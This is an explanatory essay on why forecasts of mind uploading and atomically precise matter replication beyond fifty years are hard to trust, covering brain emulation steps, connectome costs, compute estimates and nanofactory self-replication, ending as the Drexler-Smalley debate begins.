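# Mind uploading and matter replication as long-range predictions: why forecasts beyond fifty years are judged unreliable

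## Mind uploading, matter replication and what it means to date them

Mind uploading is the transfer or copying of a person's mind to a computer. Matter replication is a general term for machines that would build arbitrary objects from simple raw materials under molecular control, whether or not the machines also copy themselves. Nobody has achieved either. Forecasters regularly predict dates for both, often fifty years or more ahead, and many writers consider such dates nearly worthless. Judging that view requires some knowledge of both technologies and of what a person claims when predicting a date for one.

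### Mind uploading

The main proposed method of mind uploading is whole brain emulation, which means building a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's function closely enough to behave as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the basic plan, which is to scan a brain's structure in detail, turn the scan into software, and run the software on a powerful enough computer.

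*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps involved. Researchers record the activity of neurons while the organism is alive. After it dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections that are often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses, adjust them to fit the recorded activity, and connect the model to a robotic or simulated body.

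Emulating a brain requires more than simulating it. Sandberg and Bostrom model the brain as a system with inputs I, whose state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its internal rule is also f, give or take a relabelling of the states. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

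The definition is probably too demanding if taken strictly. Tiny differences grow quickly in chaotic systems, and the brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics, so even an excellent copy would drift from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

The blog post *Your mind will not be uploaded* compares the popular idea of uploading to running an old arcade game on a modern PC. The comparison is imperfect because programmers know which features of the old machine matter (the bits in memory and what happens to them) and can ignore the electronics underneath, while nobody yet knows which features of a brain matter. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that there is a level of detail, between the atom and the whole brain, below which activity can be replaced by a summary of its effects. They accept that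 whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

A forecast also needs to specify the event it dates, because two forecasters who name the same year may have different events in mind. Sandberg and Bostrom rank several possible events, with a complete scan low on the list. Higher up is a model that shows generic brain activity, such as sleep and waking, and above that is one with the full range of human behaviour and learning. Only at the level they call "individual brain emulation" does the model resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills, which is what uploading a person requires. The term "whole-brain" also needs a definition. Zanichelli and colleagues apply it to a model that includes at least 90% of the neurons, so a model of a human brain, which has about 86 billion, could leave out more than eight billion and still qualify.

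Some people would also require the upload to be conscious, or to be the same person as the original. The philosopher David Chalmers treats both as open questions (Chalmers 2014, in *Mind Uploading*). These requirements affect the predicted date only by changing what would count as success.

### Matter replication

The main technology behind matter replication is atomically precise manufacturing, which means making products with every atom in the position the design specifies. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short investigation by a grant-making foundation, adds to this definition that the products would be large enough to see and handle, defined by data files, and made from abundant raw materials.

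The engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea of matter replication to a wide public in 1986. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) compares it to the computer, which could replace the typewriter, the calculator and the record player because it arranges bits into whatever pattern a program requires. A "nanofactory" would do the same with small building blocks of matter. He expects a ten-kilogram factory to make ten kilograms of products in a few hours or less, an estimate based on design studies because no such factory exists. Drexler notes that chemists work far more indirectly, combining molecules in various sequences with only limited control over how they join.

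"Nanotechnology" is a much broader term than "atomically precise manufacturing". It includes carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold into designed shapes) and microscopes that can image single atoms. Open Philanthropy excludes all of these from atomically precise manufacturing because none of them allows programmable manufacture of large objects. A forecast that nanotechnology will flourish can therefore come true, and arguably has, without anyone coming close to building a nanofactory.

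"Replicator" causes worse confusion, since people use it for three different machines.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine in the 1940s. His "universal constructor" reads a coded description and builds whatever the description specifies, which can include another constructor. Foresight Institute's *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies* defines a replicator as a system that can build copies of itself when it has raw materials and energy. The definition doesn't require a particular size or atomic precision, so it covers a bacterium and would also cover a robot factory that could build another one.

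A **molecular assembler** is Drexler's proposed nanoscale machine that places reactive molecules where a design requires them. Kurzweil, in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, presents it as von Neumann's constructor applied to atoms and molecular fragments, which may help explain why people confuse the two. However, an assembler does not have to copy itself and cannot do so alone. In a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler writes that it would need materials, energy, other nanomachines to process them, a molecular tape of instructions, and a reader to turn the tape into arm movements, and that only the whole set could build another set. Drexler later dropped the self-copying design as needlessly complex and inefficient, and his 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes desktop-scale factories instead.

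Unlike the other two machines, the fictional device that duplicates any object needs a way to read the original. An assembler works from a written design, but a duplicator would have to record the position of every atom in an existing object. One such machine is the "teletransporter" that Chalmers discusses, which makes a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person out of new matter. The claim that a duplicator could copy any object is also too strong. Drexler conceded that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", a remark that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* contrasts with the phrase "universal assembler". Kurzweil adds that the products would have to be chemically stable and that any particular assembler could use only the parts supplied to it.

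Serious forecasts of matter replication are about assemblers and nanofactories. Readers who picture a science-fiction replicator will find these forecasts either absurd or far more exciting than they are.

### Five kinds of claim

Suppose someone says that mind uploading "is coming". That could mean any of five things, and different evidence would count against each.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would show it to be wrong |
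|---|---|---|
| It is physically possible | Some computer could run an emulation of a human brain | Proof that no level of detail short of the whole physical system is enough |
| It will happen some day | Somebody will eventually run one | Proof of impossibility, or the end of civilisation; waiting never settles it |
| It will happen by a given year | Somebody will run one by 2100 | The year 2101 arrives without one |
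| It will happen after another event | Somebody will run one within 20 years of the first mouse emulation | The mouse emulation works and 20 years pass |
| A full probability distribution over years | A stated chance for every year, plus a chance of never | No single outcome, unless the forecast gave it zero chance; only a long record of such forecasts |

People can easily be sure that a technology is possible without having an opinion about when it will arrive. A biochemist who studies ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions, is certain that molecular machines can build things to order because she watches them do it. She may still have no idea when a factory will make laptops this way. Her evidence is about chemistry, so she can't infer from it how many problems remain unsolved or whether anyone will pay to solve them.

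She is not certain of every version of the possibility claim either. Ribosomes make proteins, but a general-purpose assembler would have to do much more. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced a debate between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley over whether such devices are physically possible. Twelve years later, Open Philanthropy found little consensus on feasibility. A forecaster who names a year for matter replication is therefore also making the disputed claim that it is possible.

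Claims that something will happen "some day" are common and easy to make. In an article that Slashdot reposted in 2025, a neuroscientist lists enormous obstacles and still concludes that "one day, mind uploading will be a reality" (Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*). This prediction has no deadline, so the passage of time can't prove it wrong. Claims that depend on another event are more useful. Sandberg and Bostrom link the two technologies in this way, expecting molecular nanotechnology to speed up brain emulation if nanotechnology arrives first. A person can accept that claim without knowing when either will arrive. The same is true of claims that begin with an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems and capability rises very fast.

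Forecasts that give a full distribution of dates are rarer. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 imaginary futures from his own assumptions about computing, scanning and neuroscience. He reports a 50% chance of whole brain emulation before 2064, "if it ever arrives". That condition excludes the roughly 20% of his futures in which it never arrives because computers never become good enough. Including those futures lowers the chance of success before 2064 to about 40% (half of the remaining 80%). Sandberg warns against taking the 20% as a serious estimate, and the model also assumes that scientists can work out how to turn a scan into a running emulation. Still, quoting the median date without its condition can overstate the chance of success that the model gives.

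### The vocabulary of forecasting

Four terms come up constantly in arguments about such dates.

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about. There is no agreed minimum horizon for a long-range forecast, but some definitions start at ten years, according to EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting*. A fifty-year horizon is five times that long. According to Marvin Minsky's foreword to Drexler's book, Arthur C. Clarke put the limit for predicting technology in any detail at roughly fifty years.

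A forecaster is *well calibrated* if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about seventy of every hundred events given a 70% chance should occur. The first human upload can happen only once, so its date will be little evidence of whether anyone's probabilities were calibrated.

A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and the hard part of using one is choosing the kind. Sandberg thinks that scanning a brain may take about as long as other big measurement projects did, but that nobody can yet say which past projects resemble turning a scan into a working model. He argues that by the time anyone can, the comparison will be too late to help.

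A *hazard rate* is the probability that something happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives about a 40% chance within fifty years and 63% within a hundred.

### A strong thesis and a weak one

The claim that long-range dates are unreliable has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a date for mind uploading or matter replication more than about fifty years away gives no information about when it will happen. In the weak form, the date gives some information, but a realistic probability distribution is very wide, perhaps a century or more across, with a real chance that the technology never arrives.

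An exchange about AI comes close to the strong form. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that uploading, nanobots and superintelligent AI are compatible with all known laws of physics. He says one learns "to hedge and equivocate" when asked how long a hard problem will take, but if forced to guess, he would put human-level AI many centuries or millennia away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was distant. Yudkowsky wrote that powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible both when they were a century away and when they were five years away.

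If the strong thesis is right, it counts against sceptics as much as enthusiasts. Someone who holds it cannot say that uploading is certainly centuries off, because that is also a claim about timing. Hardly anyone would bet at even odds on a human upload by next January, so people know something about the timing. A defender of the strong thesis therefore has to explain where this knowledge begins to fail and show that it runs out completely at longer horizons. The weak form is easier to defend, but it can easily become empty, because a wide enough distribution is consistent with almost any outcome.

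Evidence about unsolved technical steps, past forecasts and unforeseen discoveries therefore needs testing against both versions of the thesis. If forecasters' fifty-year dates for new technologies beat guesswork even slightly, that would count against the strong version. The weak version could still hold if those dates had error bars a century wide.

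## What stands between today's neuroscience and a human brain emulation

To emulate a human brain, researchers would have to preserve it, scan it, trace its wiring, work out what each neuron and synapse does, run a model of it on a computer, and check that the model behaves as the brain did. Some of these steps are getting cheaper or faster at a measurable rate, so forecasters can extend the trend. Others require knowledge that nobody has yet. A single unsolved step can delay emulation, however quickly the others improve.

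Researchers are starting with small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues survey five species, and their figures show how far the data fall behind as brains get larger.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by 2025 | Neurons recorded at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in about ten individuals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80% |
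| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, in both sexes | Most of the brain, but without separating every cell |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or roughly 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | A few tiny regions, in patients |

### Preserving and scanning the brain

Neuroscientists routinely fix dead brain tissue with chemicals, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that emulation would require them to handle much larger volumes with far less tolerance for damage. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, the physicist Richard Jones points out that a scan of a dead brain would miss its electrical state, its ion gradients and what its molecules were doing. How much this matters depends on where a brain stores memories and skills. Nobody yet knows how good preservation has to be, so nobody can measure progress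 towards that standard.

Scanning has a clearer path than recording from living brains. Technicians can take as long as they need to image preserved tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no physical limit of the kind that affects live recording. The obstacle is the amount of data. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and images of a human brain would fill 2,000 to 2,800, although new compression methods can shrink such files by up to 128 times.

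In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026). The US National Institutes of Health is funding a project that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

A newer method, expansion microscopy, may reduce the cost. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, enlarging the tissue up to twenty times, so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out synapses. They can also stain particular proteins in the swollen tissue, whereas electron microscopes reveal little about which molecules are present.

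### Tracing the wiring

Tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins pieces of different neurons. People then correct these mistakes, a task called proofreading. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. The Wellcome Trust expected proofreading a whole mouse brain to cost $7–21 billion, more than twenty times as much as imaging it.

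In the cubic millimetre of human brain, researchers have fully proofread only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports that this took over three and a half hours per neuron and calculates that a whole human brain would take about 300 billion person-hours at that rate. That equals 150 million people working full-time for a year. AI tracing tools are already sharply reducing the work.

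The cost of fully mapping a neuron is the best-measured trend on the path to human brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 in 2025 dollars. In recent zebrafish projects, the figure was roughly $100. The cost has therefore halved about every five and a half years. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require a cost of about one cent per neuron, 10,000 times lower than in the zebrafish projects. At the historical pace, this would take about seventy more years, until the 2090s.

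*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030, which would be a hundredfold fall in five years. At that rate, it would reach one cent by about 2035.

Forecasters can therefore get dates about sixty years apart from the same cost data, depending on whether they rely on the trend of the past forty years or projections for the next five. The historical trend is also uncertain because it rests on a handful of projects with different species. The cost per neuron varies greatly, and proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron. A larger budget would also bring the date forward, since $100 billion would pay for a human connectome at about $1 per neuron.

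Estimates differ even for the next animal, the mouse. Schons sees a path to a complete mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, while *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, from MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research, gives 10 to 15 years.

### Working out what each neuron does

Besides the connectome, a modeller needs to know how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. That depends partly on its ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane) and on the receptors at its synapses. According to Schons, even a single digital neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of adjustable parameters.

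Modellers set these parameters from recordings of living neurons. The amount of data that recording instruments can collect each second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, but every method involves a compromise. Optical methods can follow up to a million neurons in a mouse, but usually too slowly to detect each spike (the brief electrical pulse with which most neurons signal). Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but in a few thousand neurons at most. Most neurons in a large brain are also too deep for light to reach, and inserting electrodes damages tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

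Researchers would therefore have to infer function from structure. They hope to learn from small animals how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine its behaviour, and then apply those rules to brains they can scan but can't fully record. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this as an unsolved challenge, and Schons calls the approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". An emulation of a particular person would depend almost completely on this approach, because nobody could record more than a tiny fraction of that person's neurons during life.

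### The worm that nobody has emulated

The worm *C. elegans* shows how much work can remain after a brain's wiring has been mapped. Biologists published the wiring of its 300 neurons in 1986, after 15 years of mapping. Forty years later, nobody has produced a convincing emulation of the worm.

Many people have tried to simulate a worm. OpenWorm, a community project started in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl, but its nervous system drove the body without receiving sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, includes this feedback and reproduces the zigzag movement with which the worm follows a chemical trail. It models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces no other behaviours.

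Modellers lack measurements, not computing power. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. But the BAAIWorm team could check only five neurons against direct electrical recordings, and estimated the properties of the rest from neurons with similar functions. No model yet includes the worm's neuropeptides, a family of more than 300 chemical messengers.

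Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains, told the McGovern Institute that the worm's case shows a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. In a 2023 experiment that supports him, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy because some chemical messages travel outside the synapses.

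In reply to critics who cite the worm, Schons argues that its neurons are harder to record than those of some much larger animals. The worm's head swings nearly twice its diameter every second as it crawls, and its body twists into shapes that no current software can track. The best recordings capture about half the neurons in an immobilised worm and less than a third in a freely moving one. Zanichelli and colleagues add that many of the worm's neurons use gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, and that it relies unusually heavily on signals outside the synapses. A fly or a fish might therefore be easier to emulate, despite having hundreds of times as many neurons.

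Both explanations may be right, and more data would help in either case. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The networks' errors shrank at a steady rate as the team added data, which suggests that predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the networks would only forecast the worm's activity, without capturing the mechanism that produces it.

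Emulation has proved hard to forecast even for the worm C. elegans, which has one of the simplest nervous systems that biologists study. When its wiring diagram was published in 1986, a forecast of an emulation within a few years would have seemed reasonable, because the diagram seemed to be the hard part, but that forecast would have been wrong by decades.

### Running the model

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 GPUs. According to Schons, the simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The team had to guess most of the wiring by extrapolating from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. They showed that a computer can run a network with as many neurons as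 a human brain, but they didn't model any actual person's brain.

Schons estimates that running a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20,000 modern GPUs, which would spend most of their time moving data. More detailed neurons would need far more computing power. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail and estimate how many calculations per second (FLOPS) emulating a human brain would take at each level.

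They also estimate the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough computing power. They base the optimistic dates on processing power per dollar growing tenfold every 3.7 years, which was the trend for supercomputers, and the cautious dates on it taking 6.4 years, the trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOPS | Optimistic date | Cautious date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
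| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons, their spikes and the state of their synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
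| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Positions of those complexes within the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Every individual molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

They give no figures for the two coarsest levels, which treat whole brain regions as units, or for the finest, which would include quantum effects.

The optimistic date for level 4 has passed, but the hardware is still too expensive. A tenth of the machine Schons describes would provide 10¹⁸ FLOPS, but GPUs of this kind cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so even that tenth would cost tens of millions.

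The choice of level has an even larger effect on the date. When Sandberg and Bostrom polled experts at a workshop in 2007, most favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Level 6 requires ten million times the computing of level 4, which delays the date by 25 years on the optimistic trend and 45 years on the cautious one. When Sandberg later modelled arrival dates at the Future of Humanity Institute, he chose the level at random, usually close to level 5.

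### Why nobody knows how much detail is enough

A system has what Sandberg and Bostrom call "scale separation" when its small details make no difference to what happens on a larger scale. Physicists can model how a laser's light grows and fades without following its atoms, but a coarse model of a turbulent fluid soon goes wrong because tiny motions keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation, but this isn't obvious. Experimenters have influenced an animal's decisions about what it senses by stimulating individual neurons, so small disturbances can sometimes have large effects.

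Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing this directly by building a model with as much detail as possible, then removing one kind of detail at a time to see when its behaviour changes. The test requires a detailed model that already works, and researchers don't yet have one even for the worm. Jeffrey Brown, another doctoral student whom the McGovern Institute interviewed, says that some researchers think recordings of brain activity are sufficient, others insist on biophysical accuracy, and there is no consensus on what would be "good enough".

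Jones believes an emulation would have to include individual molecules. He compares the brain to the processor in a mobile phone. Processors differ slightly at the atomic level, but engineers can still predict what they will compute because they designed the circuits to behave the same way despite those differences. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect the same clean separation between its physics and its information processing. The brain's signals also keep changing its physical structure, for example when learning strengthens a synapse.

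Jones then argues that the brain's various processes all depend on proteins changing shape. An ion channel opens because a protein changes shape in response to a voltage. Other proteins change shape to make a synapse release its chemical messengers, and further changes of shape make the synapse stronger or weaker. An amoeba has no neurons, but it finds food with the same kind of molecular machinery. Jones concludes that the molecule is the basic unit of information processing in living things, and that a true simulation would have to work at that scale, which he considers far beyond any foreseeable computer. The roadmap's figures for level 10 are broadly consistent with this, since even its optimistic date is in the twenty-second century.

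Someone who thinks that connections and their strengths carry most of the information can accept nearly all of Jones's biology. Synapses work through molecules, but a model doesn't necessarily have to follow each one. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a simple description of how a synapse affects signals, and how its strength changes, might replace the detailed chemistry. Jones arguably helps their case when he emphasises that water molecules constantly jostle the brain's proteins and make their behaviour partly random. If a person's memories survive this jostling, they probably don't depend on the exact state of every molecule, though they may well depend on how many there are of each kind.

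Experiments also give this view some support. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in a part of one young zebrafish's brain that helps control its eyes. They built a very simple model from the synapse counts, with some help from earlier studies of the same circuit. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in recordings from 20 other fish.

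In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled the whole fly brain using its wiring, the strength of each connection, and whether each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. By simulating sugar signals in the model's taste neurons, they correctly identified neurons that real flies need to start feeding.

These models worked for circuits that biologists already understood quite well, and neither model can learn. Schons notes that Shiu's team also silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, finds early work based on connectomes promising, but she says the challenge is to extend it to whole brains, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do.

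Wiring clearly carries a lot of information about simple behaviour, but it is much less clear that it carries enough to reproduce a person. Jones's strongest point may be the practical one that each synapse has its own properties, which change over time, and a modeller who doesn't simulate the molecules has to measure those properties instead. Even if a few numbers per synapse were enough, researchers would have to obtain them from dead tissue. Protein stains might provide some of them, but Schons warns that an accurate model could need hundreds of different molecular labels.

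### Claims of an uploaded fly

Researchers can test an emulation by comparing its activity with recordings they didn't use to build it, or by connecting it to a body and seeing if it behaves like the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard criteria for success. They rated existing models on ten aspects of realism, and none did well on all ten.

Without agreed criteria, it is easy to claim too much. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Futurism's headline, *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, was typical of the coverage. Eon claimed that this was the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body.

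The brain model was essentially the one that Shiu, now a scientist at Eon, had published two years earlier to study feeding and grooming. Eon had connected it to a simulated body but hadn't released that part, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how much of the movement came from the fly's wiring. Futurism reported that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but the passage it quotes from the 2024 paper is about which neurons respond to tastes and help to start feeding.

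Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, but nobody will have a complete mouse connectome by then unless mapping goes much faster than even Schons expects.

More claims followed in September 2026, when the Janelia research campus, with help from Google, released the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. It covers over 166,000 neurons, and programmers were soon using it to play Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

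Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly appears to play a rhythm game, admitted that it worked on only one track and made little use of what the fly saw.

Genuine emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish may still be fairly close. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, reported an estimate of three to eight years. The zebrafish could provide an especially good test because researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then scanned the same animal's brain. Once they trace the wiring, which Schons expected to happen in 2026, they can check how well it predicts the recorded activity. Mice are much further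 behind. The Allen Institute describes a model of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex, about 0.3% of a mouse brain.

Success with these animals still wouldn't show that researchers could copy an individual, which mind uploading requires. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because they will combine data from many animals. Even between worms of the same age and sex, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ. A model that averages over such differences might behave like a typical worm without matching any particular one.

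### Which steps a forecaster can extrapolate

Forecasters can extrapolate the costs of scanning, tracing and computing, which have fallen for decades, and engineers know roughly how much further they have to fall. Forecasters can also extrapolate recording capacity for small animals, but in mammals that trend is likely to meet physical limits before the whole brain can be recorded.

Inferring function from structure depends on discovering a rule. Researchers can count the neurons they have traced, but they can't measure how close they are to finding that rule or the level of detail that an emulation needs. The unknown level of detail also affects the steps with measurable trends, because it determines what the preserved tissue must retain, what the scan must show and how much computing the model will use.

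Views about the main obstacle have changed. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and funding for scanning facilities were the factors most likely to delay large simulations, although they recognised that inferring the properties of neurons would take a "research push". They saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate straight away. By 2025 computers had improved enormously, but nobody had completely emulated any animal. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms.

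The missing discovery might come quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could make a large difference. Researchers might learn from the zebrafish data that wiring and a few protein labels are enough, or that each neuron needs hundreds of measurements that nobody knows how to make. Until they find out, a date based on scanning and computing trends only estimates when someone could afford the equipment for a human emulation, and a working emulation could follow soon afterwards, much later or never.

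## What stands between today's chemistry and a machine that builds any object

Forecasters of brain emulation can at least extrapolate the cost of scanning and computing, but those who forecast matter replication have only a proof that a machine can in principle copy itself, some detailed designs that nobody has built, and a few recent experiments in which chemists pressed carbon atoms into place two at a time.

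### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

A machine that copies itself seems to need a complete plan of itself. Because the plan is part of the machine, it would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having the machine use one description in two ways, as instructions to follow when building the new machine and as data to copy into it.

His design has four parts. The builder (A) reads a description and makes whatever it describes. The copier (B) duplicates a description without interpreting it. The controller (C) runs the other two in order. The fourth part is the description, which covers A, B and C and leaves itself out. If D stands for the description of A + B + C, the machine copies itself in three steps:

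1. A reads D and builds a new A + B + C.
2. B makes a second D.
3. C attaches the second D to the new machine, which is now identical to the original.

Living cells divide the work in much the same way. Ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions, while other molecules copy the DNA regardless of what it encodes. A ribosome makes roughly one mistake in several thousand amino acids, but a cell copies its DNA with about one error in a billion letters, or fewer. Cells can tolerate more errors in proteins because they can discard the faulty ones, whereas errors in DNA pass to their descendants.

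Von Neumann designed his machine in a cellular automaton, an imaginary grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. In 1968 the computer scientist Edgar Codd found a version that needed only eight states, but he never gave a complete implementation. Programmers first got a version of von Neumann's machine running in the 1990s, about half a century after he designed it. It took that long even though the grid has no chemistry, its blank squares never run out and its parts never break.

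The proof removes one reason for thinking that self-copying machines are impossible. It doesn't identify any molecules that could serve as the builder, or show how to make the first one, so it doesn't help predict when such a machine could be built.

### Drexler's nanofactory

Drexler worked out the engineering of a physical builder in *Nanosystems* and summarised it in one of the letters that Baum introduced. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, and chemists rely on some parts of a molecule being more reactive than others. In Drexler's scheme, conveyors and positioning devices would bring reactive molecules together at a chosen place and angle, a process chemists call *mechanosynthesis*.

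One of his examples is a tool that carries a reactive carbon fragment. The tool moves towards a strained double bond on the workpiece, and the fragment inserts there. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break half of the double bond between it and the fragment, and pulls away to break the other half.

A nanofactory would contain vast numbers of such tools. The smallest devices would make molecular parts, and larger ones would join these into bigger parts until the product was large enough to see. Computers would control the process. The products could include more nanofactories. Drexler expected the machinery to be fast because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often. He calculated that each device could carry out at least a million reactions a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

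A single device that placed two atoms at a time, a million times a second, would be too slow to make visible objects. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so the device would need about 800 million years to make one gram. Making a gram in an hour would take about seven trillion devices. Nobody could assemble that many individually, so building objects this way depends on machines that make more machines.

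### Thirty doublings

If each gram of nanofactory can build another gram, one gram becomes 2ⁿ grams after n doublings. Thirty doublings are enough to reach a thousand tonnes, or a billion grams, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion.

The time this takes depends on the doubling time. If a factory could make its own weight in a few hours, as Drexler estimated, the doubling time would be perhaps three hours, and thirty doublings would take less than four days. At one doubling a day they would take a month, and at one a year, thirty years. Growth would slow whenever raw materials, energy or cooling ran short.

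The date on which the thousandth tonne appears is therefore

T = t₀ + 30d,

where d is the doubling time and t₀ is the date of the first working gram. Drexler's calculations concern d. They don't constrain t₀ at all. If the first gram arrived in 2050, the thousandth tonne would follow within the week, and the same would be true if the first gram arrived in 2250. Starting from a single machine with the mass of a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, would add only forty doublings, or five days. Nearly all the waiting would come before the first copy, while people tried to build a replicator with tools that can't replicate.

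Exponential growth would also give a forecaster little warning. Someone tracking the total mass of nanofactories would record zero every year until the first one worked.

A population of self-copying machines grows only if each machine makes more than one working copy, on average, before it wears out. Suppose that a copy takes a billion steps, that any mistake ruins it, and that each machine attempts ten copies. More than a tenth of the copies must work, which requires an average of fewer than about two errors per billion steps. A machine that could test its parts and discard the bad ones, as cells do, could tolerate many more errors.

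### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

In 2001 Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, considered how soon Drexler's nanoscale robots would arrive. "The simple answer is never," he wrote in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, an article in Scientific American. Drexler and seven co-authors published a rebuttal that year, and Smalley and Drexler exchanged public letters in 2003.

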